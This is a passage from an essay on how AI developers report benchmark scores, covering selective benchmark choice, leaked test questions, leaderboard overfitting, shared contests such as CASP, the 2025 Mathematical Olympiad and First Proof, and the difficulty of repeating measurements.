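Baack and colleagues studied which benchmarks developers choose to mention when they announce a model. They read the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, and recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks mentioned. They then sorted the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, which let them compare the makers' descriptions with the developers'.

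The developers reported few of the same benchmarks. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. A customer who wanted to compare two models would often have found few tests in common.

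These percentages make the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because a test that one company used once counts as much as one that nearly everyone used. Almost three-quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. Some variety is also reasonable, since a model that generates speech needs different tests from one that writes code.

The changing labels are harder to excuse, because the developers were describing the same benchmark. Different questions might have justified a new label. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba at one point listed it under "text".

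Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for presenting progress. They also found 36 benchmarks that developers had wholly or partly created and then used to test their own models. Developers kept using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, after outside researchers had challenged many of its biology and chemistry answers, and more than 60% of its mentions came after that criticism.

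The evidence supports the conclusion about marketing, but it cannot show how often companies hide bad results, because that would require a list of the tests each company ran but did not report. The researchers found that no highlighted benchmark dealt with safety, but they deliberately excluded model cards, where developers usually put safety results. One author assigned the categories, though the others reviewed them.

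Better reporting by developers is not enough if the tests themselves are poorly documented. The European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, written by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. It groups the criticisms under nine headings, such as poor construct validity (a test not measuring the ability it is said to measure), misaligned incentives and the gaming of results. A recurring complaint was that it was hard to find out how, when or by whom a test set had been made. One cause the paper mentions is that machine-learning researchers give data work less prestige than building models. Reuse makes the problem worse, and one study the paper cites found that more than 70%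 of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers had come from another field.

The reviewers started from one critical paper, followed its references and the later work that cited it, and kept only publications mainly about problems with benchmarks. This method is good for finding out what can go wrong, but it can't show how many benchmarks have each fault, because nobody has a reason to write such a paper about a sound benchmark.

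### A standard for reporting dangerous abilities

Several groups have tried to turn complaints like these into checklists. In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied a three-page form for developers to fill in. Most of the form covers familiar topics, such as how the testers wrote and graded the questions and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. Developers are also asked to state what result would have overturned their conclusion.

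Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the system card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, which described an exercise in which teams worked on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that readers could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

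Readers have more reason to believe a company that states in advance what score would change its decision, because ignoring that score later could embarrass it. Without a stated score, readers can see the evidence and the decision but not whether different evidence would have changed the decision. Developers can reasonably object that no single number captures this kind of risk, but they could still describe a combination of results that would have changed their minds.

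### Reading one reported score

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that have definite answers and sometimes involve images.

The release settles part of the first item on the list. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's accounts of how it tested earlier models are the best guides to the test procedure. According to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page that summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The Opus 5 card also lists the websites Anthropic blocked during the test. Settings can change between models, so a reader has to confirm each one for Fable 5.2.

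| Item | What Anthropic has published | For which model | What to confirm for the 74.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Fable and Mythos share one model | Fable 5.2 | Whether another model answered any questions |
| Prompts | The instructions for some other tests | Opus 5 | The wording used for this test |
| Tools | Web search, page fetching and code, with up to 3 million tokens | Mythos Preview | The same tools and limit |
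| Attempts | Five runs on many tests, one on others | Opus 5 | One run or an average |
| Exclusions | More than 50 blocked web patterns | Opus 5 | The current list, and how refusals count |
| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Which model, and how often it errs |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals on several tests | Opus 5 | An interval for this score |
| Failures | Answers found in leaked copies count as wrong | Mythos Preview | How many there were |
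| Sample transcripts | A Claude model reviews them all for leaks | Mythos Preview | Whether outsiders can read any |

A reader can estimate the score's uncertainty. If the model answered all 2,500 questions once, it got 1,855 right, and the 95% interval is about 1.7 points either way. The score is 9.5 points above that of Mythos Preview, far more than chance would explain. But the difference measures the improvement in the model only if the tools, token limit and grader stayed the same. Changing the grader should matter less here than for long research reports, because these questions have short answers.

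Readers also need to know which questions Anthropic used. Some developers report results on the text-only questions, and Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix these scores with full-set scores, which are generally lower. Zoom sells AI products and appears in such rankings, but a reader can check this warning by comparing the two scores for any model that has both.

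The safeguards could also affect the score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had refused 9% of the questions on this test and scored 53%. If a substitute model answered the refused questions, it could have earned up to 9 of those 53 points. This remains relevant because Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* describes the tested configuration as maximum effort with "Default Fallback".

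A model with web access might also find the answers online. Anthropic's harness checked each web address against a list of blocked patterns and did not open any that matched. The patterns cover the test's own website, file-sharing sites, individual posts on X, a discussion on Hacker News and a page on the shopping site AliExpress. This list is probably the most checkable part of the report. Anyone can search for a distinctive phrase from a question, and if they find a copy with the answer on a site missing from the list, the procedure has a gap. Readers cannot tell from the list whether the model saw the questions in training.

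Even if the 74.2% were accurate, readers could disagree about what it means. Baack and colleagues count 41% of the questions as mathematics. Physics, chemistry, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 25%, so a model could miss all of those questions and still score 75%. A reader who wants a research assistant for history would learn more from the scores by subject.

### Reasons for withholding detail

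Some details would be dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a model helping to design a virus might help the next person who tries, and a precise description of a safety filter might help someone get past it. This is a good reason to keep the questions and transcripts of such tests private, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of attempts, the exclusions or the grader's error rate, which reveal nothing dangerous.

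Secrecy also hides faults in a test, because readers can't tell from a summary whether a question is flawed. Anthropic has not released many of the life-science tests in the Opus 5 card, including some meant to measure useful research skills, and describes each one in a few sentences. Outsiders who see the questions can find faults in them, and Anthropic says it removed nine problems from a test of biological puzzles after outside feedback.

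Testers also keep questions secret because published ones can end up in a model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, keeps its questions secret even from developers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules would have required it to let the company retain the questions. A tester in this position can publish a random sample of questions and replace them with new ones. This costs money, but it lets readers judge the quality of the rest. Publishing a blocklist involves a similar compromise, because the list also shows everybody where to look for leaked answers.

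The remaining reason for withholding details is commercial. A good harness takes months to build, and a competitor could copy it from a detailed description. A company is entitled to keep its harness private, but readers can then fairly treat the score as one for the model and harness together, and expect less from the model on its own. Trade secrets are an unconvincing reason to omit the number of runs or discarded attempts, because competitors would learn almost nothing from them.

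A developer who withholds something can at least say what it is and why. Readers then know what is missing and can ask for someone else to inspect it.

### Why vivid detail persuades

Release posts give plenty of detail, much of it of a different kind. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a film that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. An engineer asked the model to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subagents for eight days without a break, and the resulting system started up on a laptop. It had its own disk, keyboard and network drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer.

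These details make the project easy to imagine, and they may all be accurate. But a reader can't learn from them how often the engineers stepped in, how many earlier projects failed or whether the system would keep working through a week of ordinary use, so they are almost no evidence of how reliable the model is.

People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although every added detail is another thing that could be false. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because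 the second scenario can happen only if the first does.

Detail has also become easy to produce. Boyle had to pay an engraver to show readers his pump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes the customer testimonials in the Fable 5.2 release as AI-written. A customer may agree with every word of such a testimonial, but its fluency and precision no longer show that someone took trouble over it.

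Some impressive claims in a release are easy to test. The Fable 5.2 announcement also mentions solutions to two open problems about black holes, and physicists who have the solutions can look for errors in them without knowing anything about the model. Anyone with a copy of the operating system and a spare laptop can find out whether it starts. Readers would need the complete log to learn how much of the work the model did, as in the dispute over the enzyme system.

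## How shared tests and outside judges settle comparisons

Scores are hard to compare when each developer chooses its own tests and conditions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 test made of open mathematical problems, Adamczewski and Bloom write that when companies announce that an AI has solved something, they usually leave out the failures, the costs, the number of attempts and the amount of human help. Different models also usually attempt different problems.

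A shared test, run under the same published conditions for everyone, addresses all of these gaps. It does not address another gap on the list, which is that the model's training data may already have contained part of the answer.

### One task, one measure and a neutral scorer

Around 1960, several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punched cards and tried other people's methods on them. One method that had scored 78.4% in its inventors' tests scored 19.6% on the Bell Labs cards. The inventors' figure may have been accurate, since the handwriting was different, but a buyer could not have relied on it for new handwriting.

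Highleyman then mailed copies to anyone who paid for copying and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete than "this data of mine". One of the inventors, Woody Bledsoe, trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first time anyone in the field had separated training data from test data.

The US government turned this habit into a system. In the 1960s its defence research agency, DARPA, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, but the results were so disappointing that the funding ended in the 1970s. In 1986 a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, revived it with an approach later called the common task framework. All the laboratories worked on one precisely defined task and trained their systems on the same data. A neutral body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology,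 tested the systems on data the laboratories had not seen and scored them all by one measure. One complaint was that this was like "being in first grade again", but some laboratories joined the tests without any DARPA money.

Rivals who barely trust each other can still accept results from a shared test scored by an outside body. A laboratory may exaggerate how clever its method is, but not its score, because the scorer calculates that. It also cannot have prepared for the particular questions if the scorer really kept them hidden. Everyone still has to trust the scorer, but that is one body to watch instead of dozens, and it has no competing product. Funders also benefited because they no longer had to rely on engineers' own accounts of how the work was going.

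In October 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, used the same arrangement for a public contest. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. Contestants received 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. Netflix withheld about three million more for scoring and displayed the results on a public leaderboard. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part.

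A team led by AT&T researchers passed the 10% mark in June 2009. When the contest closed a month later, a rival team had tied with it on the hidden ratings, and Netflix gave the million-dollar prize to the AT&T group because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The rival team had good reason to complain, but the rules were public and both teams' entries had been scored the same way.

### The cost of using a test again

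A score on a hidden test set estimates how well a system would do on new questions of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for a good estimate: the test data must be independent of the systems, the questions must be a random sample from one source, and there must be enough of them.

How many are enough depends on how many systems take the test. For one system, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that with *n* questions the chance of a score being wrong by more than *t* is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). With *k* systems, the chance that at least one score is wrong by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k*e^(−2*nt*²) equal to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives the margin within which all *k* scores lie, with 95% confidence:

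*t* = √( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

| Systems fixed in advance | Margin with 1,000 questions | Margin with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

So one system's score on 1,000 questions is accurate to within 4.3 percentage points, and the scores of 100 systems are all accurate to within 6.4. The formula is cautious, but testing more systems does make a misleadingly high top score more likely. If 100 systems would each get half of such questions right in the long run, the luckiest will typically score about 54% on a test of 1,000 and top the leaderboard. Still, the margin grows slowly, and going from 100 systems to 10,000 adds less than two points.

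All this assumes that the developers finished their systems before seeing any scores. If they look at a score, change the system and submit it again, the new system depends partly on the test questions, and the formula no longer applies.

In an extreme case, a team that knows nothing about the subject faces 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions and submits 100 sets of random answers. About half the sets score slightly above 50%. The team reverses every answer in the others, which puts them above 50% too, and then answers each question by majority vote among the 100 sets. The combined answers will get about 60% of the test right, although the team would still get only 50% on new questions. This 10-point error is well above the 6.4 points that the formula gives for 100 honest entries. Real developers don't do this deliberately, but anyone who keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the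 ones that lower it is doing a milder version.

Netflix scored entries on two sets of ratings and kept one private, so teams could tune their entries to the leaderboard but not to the data that decided the prize. A scorer can also limit the number of entries. The most thorough way to prevent such tuning is to write new questions every time, but this is expensive.

### Protein shapes that nobody had published

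Biologists have held a contest with new questions every two years since 1994, called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published, and send competing teams only the amino acid sequences. The teams send back predicted shapes, and independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, compare these with the laboratory results. The main measure runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts close to the right place.

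In 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. It scored 87 on the hardest group of proteins, where the best entry two years earlier had scored below 60. Predictions that score above 90 are about as accurate as laboratory measurements, so some of the remaining error may have been in the measurements.

The result was good enough to make people suspicious. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave DeepMind an extra protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to determine in ten years. Nobody knew the shape, so it could not have been leaked. With AlphaFold's prediction, his group made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

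Biologists argued afterwards about how much DeepMind had solved, though few disputed the scores. AlphaFold 2 predicted the finished shape of a single chain, but not how it folds into that shape or moves afterwards. DeepMind also did not release the program until July 2021, so for more than seven months other scientists knew that the method worked but could not use it. In 2024 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first Nobel for research driven by a benchmark.

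CASP has an advantage over most AI tests because its answers come from physical measurements and grading is mostly geometry. A mathematical proof written in ordinary language needs a human judge, and people can disagree about the judge.

### Two gold-medal scores at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six new problems each worth seven points. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both gave the problems to experimental models. Each model solved the first five and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42. That was the minimum for a gold medal, and according to Scientific American only 26 of the 630 students did better. AI systems have since gone far beyond school problems, but the argument about who had the right to award the points is still instructive.

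| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Graders | The Olympiad's own coordinators | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| Standard | The criteria used for students | Unanimous agreement among the three |
| Outside witness to the model's work | None | None |
| Announcement | Monday 21 July | Saturday 19 July |

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google's result. According to Google's statement, as reprinted by IT-Online, the company was in the first group of AI developers whose models the Olympiad's coordinators officially graded. OpenAI did not take part in that process. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said its model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or the internet. It also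 said that the three medallists had graded each proof independently before agreeing on a score.

According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI's graders had not followed the official guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection has some force because OpenAI's score was right at the gold threshold, and losing one point for an untidy step would have meant silver. OpenAI did post its proofs online, though, so any mathematician could check whether they deserved a deduction.

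The coordinators had not watched the exam either. They could certify Google's proofs but not how the model produced them, so readers had to take both companies' word for how many attempts the models made, which tools they used and what help they received. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in the newsletter The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons of models with each other or with students without a controlled method "that was not self-selected by the competing teams".

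The companies also quarrelled about when they could announce their results. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, passed on a friend's report that the organizers had asked companies to wait a week to keep attention on the students, and said that OpenAI had announced before the closing ceremony. It also quoted a coordinator who called this "rude and inappropriate". *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* puts the announcement just after the ceremony. Willison's post, which has the same title as Google's, collected statements from Hassabis and from OpenAI's Noam Brown about when each company had been free to publish. The timing doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, but OpenAI got most of the publicity by grading itself and announcing first, which gives the next company less reason to wait for an outside judge.

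### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians began a series of tests called First Proof by publishing ten questions from their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They had a proof for each, about five pages long or less, that they had never shown in public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. This gave everyone time to try the questions and prevented the organizers from quietly changing an answer after seeing the attempts.

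In the organizers' own trials, the best public models had solved two of the ten problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that outside groups using teams of public models solved only one more. OpenAI appeared to have solved five with an unreleased model, and Google DeepMind six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together they may have solved eight.

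Nobody could say how much of the gap came from better models and how much from human help. Google said it had given no human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that its staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer versions after experts commented, and in some cases picked the best of a few attempts. The company also withdrew one proof it had first thought correct. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the human help and selection make five out of ten hard to interpret, just as a demonstration is hard to interpret if it was filmed ten times.

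The organizers concluded that they had to run the systems themselves. For the second batch, in June, they accepted only systems built on models that anyone could buy access to (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They ran each system on computers they controlled, for at most 24 hours and with no human input. OpenAI was the only company to enter, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three entries were harnesses from academic teams.

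Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 proofs. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each proof to two or three referees. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

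Seven of the ten problems received a passing proof from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but also consulted other models. It cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. Even with careful grading, the totals were not quite definite. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil six or seven and ChatGPT four or five, because some proofs were borderline between minor and major revisions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' own paper, counts six for ProofCouncil and four for ChatGPT.

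Technical faults and the way the problems were chosen affected the comparison in the second batch. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out, while the organizers got ChatGPT's answer to that problem on a separate retry. Before choosing the problems, the organizers had also tried them on several models, none of which solved any of the final ten. One of those models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the base of Princeton's entry, so the Princeton team started with problems its base model had already failed to solve. Technical faults also spoiled the team's run. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had not been tested on the problems beforehand, because OpenAI did not offer it on terms that kept the questions private.

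First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on 14 October. Five systems tried ten new problems with solutions of up to 12 pages, and thirty referees again graded the proofs without knowing which system had written each one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems each system passed. A system passed a problem if referees gave its proof an average correctness score of at least 0.5.

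| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | 95% range for similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 55–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 35–93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 12–74% |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0–31% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated as if the ten problems were a random sample, and they are wide. ProofCouncil is clearly better than Humanize on problems like these. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra alone is less certain, because if two equally good systems differ on only two problems, a given system will win both a quarter of the time by luck.

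An entry's score also depends on its harness, which makes models hard to compare. Three of the entries relied largely on GPT-6 Astra, yet they passed nine, seven and four problems. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, passed none, and First Proof concluded from this that models whose internals are public are much further behind than the four months a general comparison had found in May. A better harness might have got more out of Kimi K3. But the referees also read its proofs and found the model generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which is better evidence of a gap than the score of zero.

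For the first time, a wrong proof could lose points. Suppose a correct proof earns one point, a wrong one loses one and a blank counts as zero. Submitting a proof then raises the expected total only if it is more likely right than wrong. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege left some problems blank, so its three passes came from fewer than ten proofs. A mathematician who has to check every page might reasonably prefer Siege to a system that submitted ten proofs, four of them correct. After the second batch, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

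First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. That is correct if June's scores were seven and five, the top of the reported ranges. By its developers' count, ProofCouncil solved three more. The problems and the scoring had also changed since June, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two batches into one success rate.

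### Leaked questions

It is hard to keep a question secret when the system answering it runs on a company's computers. The First Proof organizers turned off data sharing when they tested the first ten questions, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. For the second batch, they used only services that promised to keep nothing. The organizers cannot reuse questions once they are public, and a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable ones a year.

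If a test has enough dated questions, its makers can check afterwards whether answers leaked into a model's training data. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of 398 research problems in theoretical computer science, separates problems that first appeared before a model's training data ended from those that appeared later. A model that had memorized answers should do better on the older problems. In one run of GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the success rates for the two groups were 17.6% and 21.3%, a gap that chance easily explains. This suggests there was no large leak, but the sample is too small to detect a minor one.

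Even when a test question is unpublished, a method for solving it may already be in print. Problem 2 of First Proof's second batch was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its author, Richard Schwartz, had proved in a 2025 article. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that proof. One reused Schwartz's labels for points and lines without citing the article. A referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that another of the proofs cited older papers on the subject but not the referee's own. The referees judged all three proofs mathematically sound. Mathematicians often adapt each other's arguments, so the problem is a fair test of a useful skill, but it doesn't show whether a system can invent a new method.

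### Whether competition narrows a field

Orr and Kang argue that contests have turned AI research into a sport, in which a higher score counts as progress regardless of the resources it took or what it leaves out. Their best example is the Netflix Prize. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By 2009 the company was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched, when they paused and whether they finished. Predicting star ratings, the task on which the leaderboard had accurately measured progress, therefore mattered less.

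Such contests also reward small, steady gains. Under the DARPA programme, researchers began testing their systems on set-aside data every hour. A laboratory that works this way will avoid an idea that would lower its score for a year before raising it. People also neglect work that isn't scored. First Proof's organizers say they test only the last stage of mathematical research, proving a statement that someone else has already formulated, because they have no good way to test whether an AI can ask an interesting question or invent a useful definition.

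Defenders of shared tests usually reply that scores have often risen because the systems got better. The protein contest is the strongest example, because biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions in ordinary laboratory work, where a system that was good only at the contest would not have helped. Even the Netflix Prize was more useful than its ending suggests. Netflix had already started using two methods from the contest's first year, which were simple enough to run.

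A contest's value depends more on what it measures than on whether researchers compete. Scores on protein shapes were useful because biologists wanted the shapes themselves. Film ratings were a proxy for what Netflix wanted, and they became a worse one during the contest. Organizers can respond by changing what they test. First Proof began to score citations and clarity separately from correctness, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. After AlphaFold 2, CASP dropped some of its old categories and added RNA molecules and proteins that take more than one shape. Each change makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

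## What happens when others repeat the test

The value of repeating a test depends on how much of the original you keep. First Proof published its problems, solutions, code, costs and system logs along with its October 2026 results. A sceptic could give GPT-6 Astra the same ten problems for about $36, the cost of the original run, and find someone to grade the proofs. If the model passed seven again, the sceptic could stop worrying that the first score was a fluke or made up, but would learn nothing about whether these ten problems are typical of mathematics.

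### Three ways to repeat a test

| What the repeater does | What agreement suggests | What disagreement may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same questions | Nobody invented the score, but faults in the questions or grader remain | Chance, or a changed model or setting |
| Rebuilds the test from its description | The score doesn't depend on one team's code | A mistake by either team, or a gap in the description |
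| Tests the same ability with new questions | The conclusion holds beyond the original questions | The old questions had leaked, or the new ones are harder |

Chance affects even an exact rerun, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5 the same 290 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's very hard mathematics test, in 32 separate runs. The model solved 29% of the problems in one run, but 46% in at least one of the 32. If someone repeats a test and the model misses one problem that its developer says it solved, that is therefore very weak evidence against the developer's claim. The total score varies less, because luck mostly averages out over hundreds of problems.

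An exact rerun also reproduces any faults in the test, and the first version of FrontierMath had many. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

Two teams with different harnesses can get the same score even when the model solves different problems in each. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight different problems in total, so it solved only four in both.

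OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on new questions because of concerns that the model had already been exposed to the old ones. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's September 2026 release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the original test and 39% on an internal version built from flaws of the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaked answers may explain part of these drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

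FrontierMath allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI, which paid for the test, has the solutions to most of the problems, while Epoch holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that access helped.

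### The experimenters' regress

When someone rebuilds a test and gets a different result, an argument often follows, because they may have done it badly. Boyle and Huygens ran into this problem, known as the experimenters' regress. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, explains that more experiments may not settle the argument, because people normally judge whether an experiment was done properly by its result, and they disagree about what the right result is.

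Collins's best-known example is the first searches for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, which should ring when a wave passed. By the mid-1970s several other groups, including some in Moscow and Glasgow, had built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber could reply that their detectors differed from his and might be less sensitive. Nobody had a known gravitational wave to check a detector against.

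The critics found ways to check Weber's work without first knowing whether the waves he reported were real. They put small electrical pulses into the cylinders, and their method of analysis detected these better than Weber's did. Weber also reported that his detector and another laboratory's had registered signals at the same moment, but the two groups had set their clocks to different time zones, and the signals were about four hours apart. Collins argued, fairly, that the pulses did not strictly settle the matter, since a real wave might affect a cylinder differently. But the clock error counts against Weber's analysis either way. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, and those waves were much too weak for Weber's cylinders to detect.

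### Twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement

Physicists wanted to make the mirrors of later detectors from a material that rings for a very long time when struck, which they measure by its quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Q values for sapphire as high as 400 million. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russians, and others wondered whether they had special crystals developed for the military.

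In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Such an excuse would have discredited a medium at a séance, but the Glasgow group still believed Checkhov because they had watched him work and had seen the readings improve or worsen as he predicted.

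Checkhov came back in June 1999 with another crystal, and after a week he and the Glasgow group measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar value from American-grown sapphire, which made it unlikely that the result depended on special crystals. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what the group had been missing was hard to put in writing. They used to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, while Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days. He hung the crystal in a very short loop of fine Chinese silk instead of the longer loops of piano wire they had used. The silk needed a little grease, but nobody could describe the right amount. Checkhov greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and the Glasgow group began to record in its notebooks whose skin the grease had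 come from.

The group's faith was more reasonable than it looks. A crystal can lose energy in many ways, but few accidents can make it ring for longer, so honest mistakes nearly always lower the reading. Suppose a newcomer fails to get the high reading 95% of the time if the claim is true and every time if it is false. Each failure is only 1.05 times as likely if the claim is false. Twenty failures would count 2.8 to 1 against the claim, or less if they had a common cause such as the wrong thread, and one high reading from an honest team would outweigh them all.

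A broken connection or a short time limit lowers an AI's test score, while a leaked answer or a lenient grader raises it. So when a repeat gives a lower score than the original, a reader has reason to check both tests for mistakes.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* called the score record-breaking, and Fortune (2025) put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%. Epoch tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025, and Dataconomy (2025) reported the result as 10%. Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* reported that the released model came third, behind OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and o3-mini.

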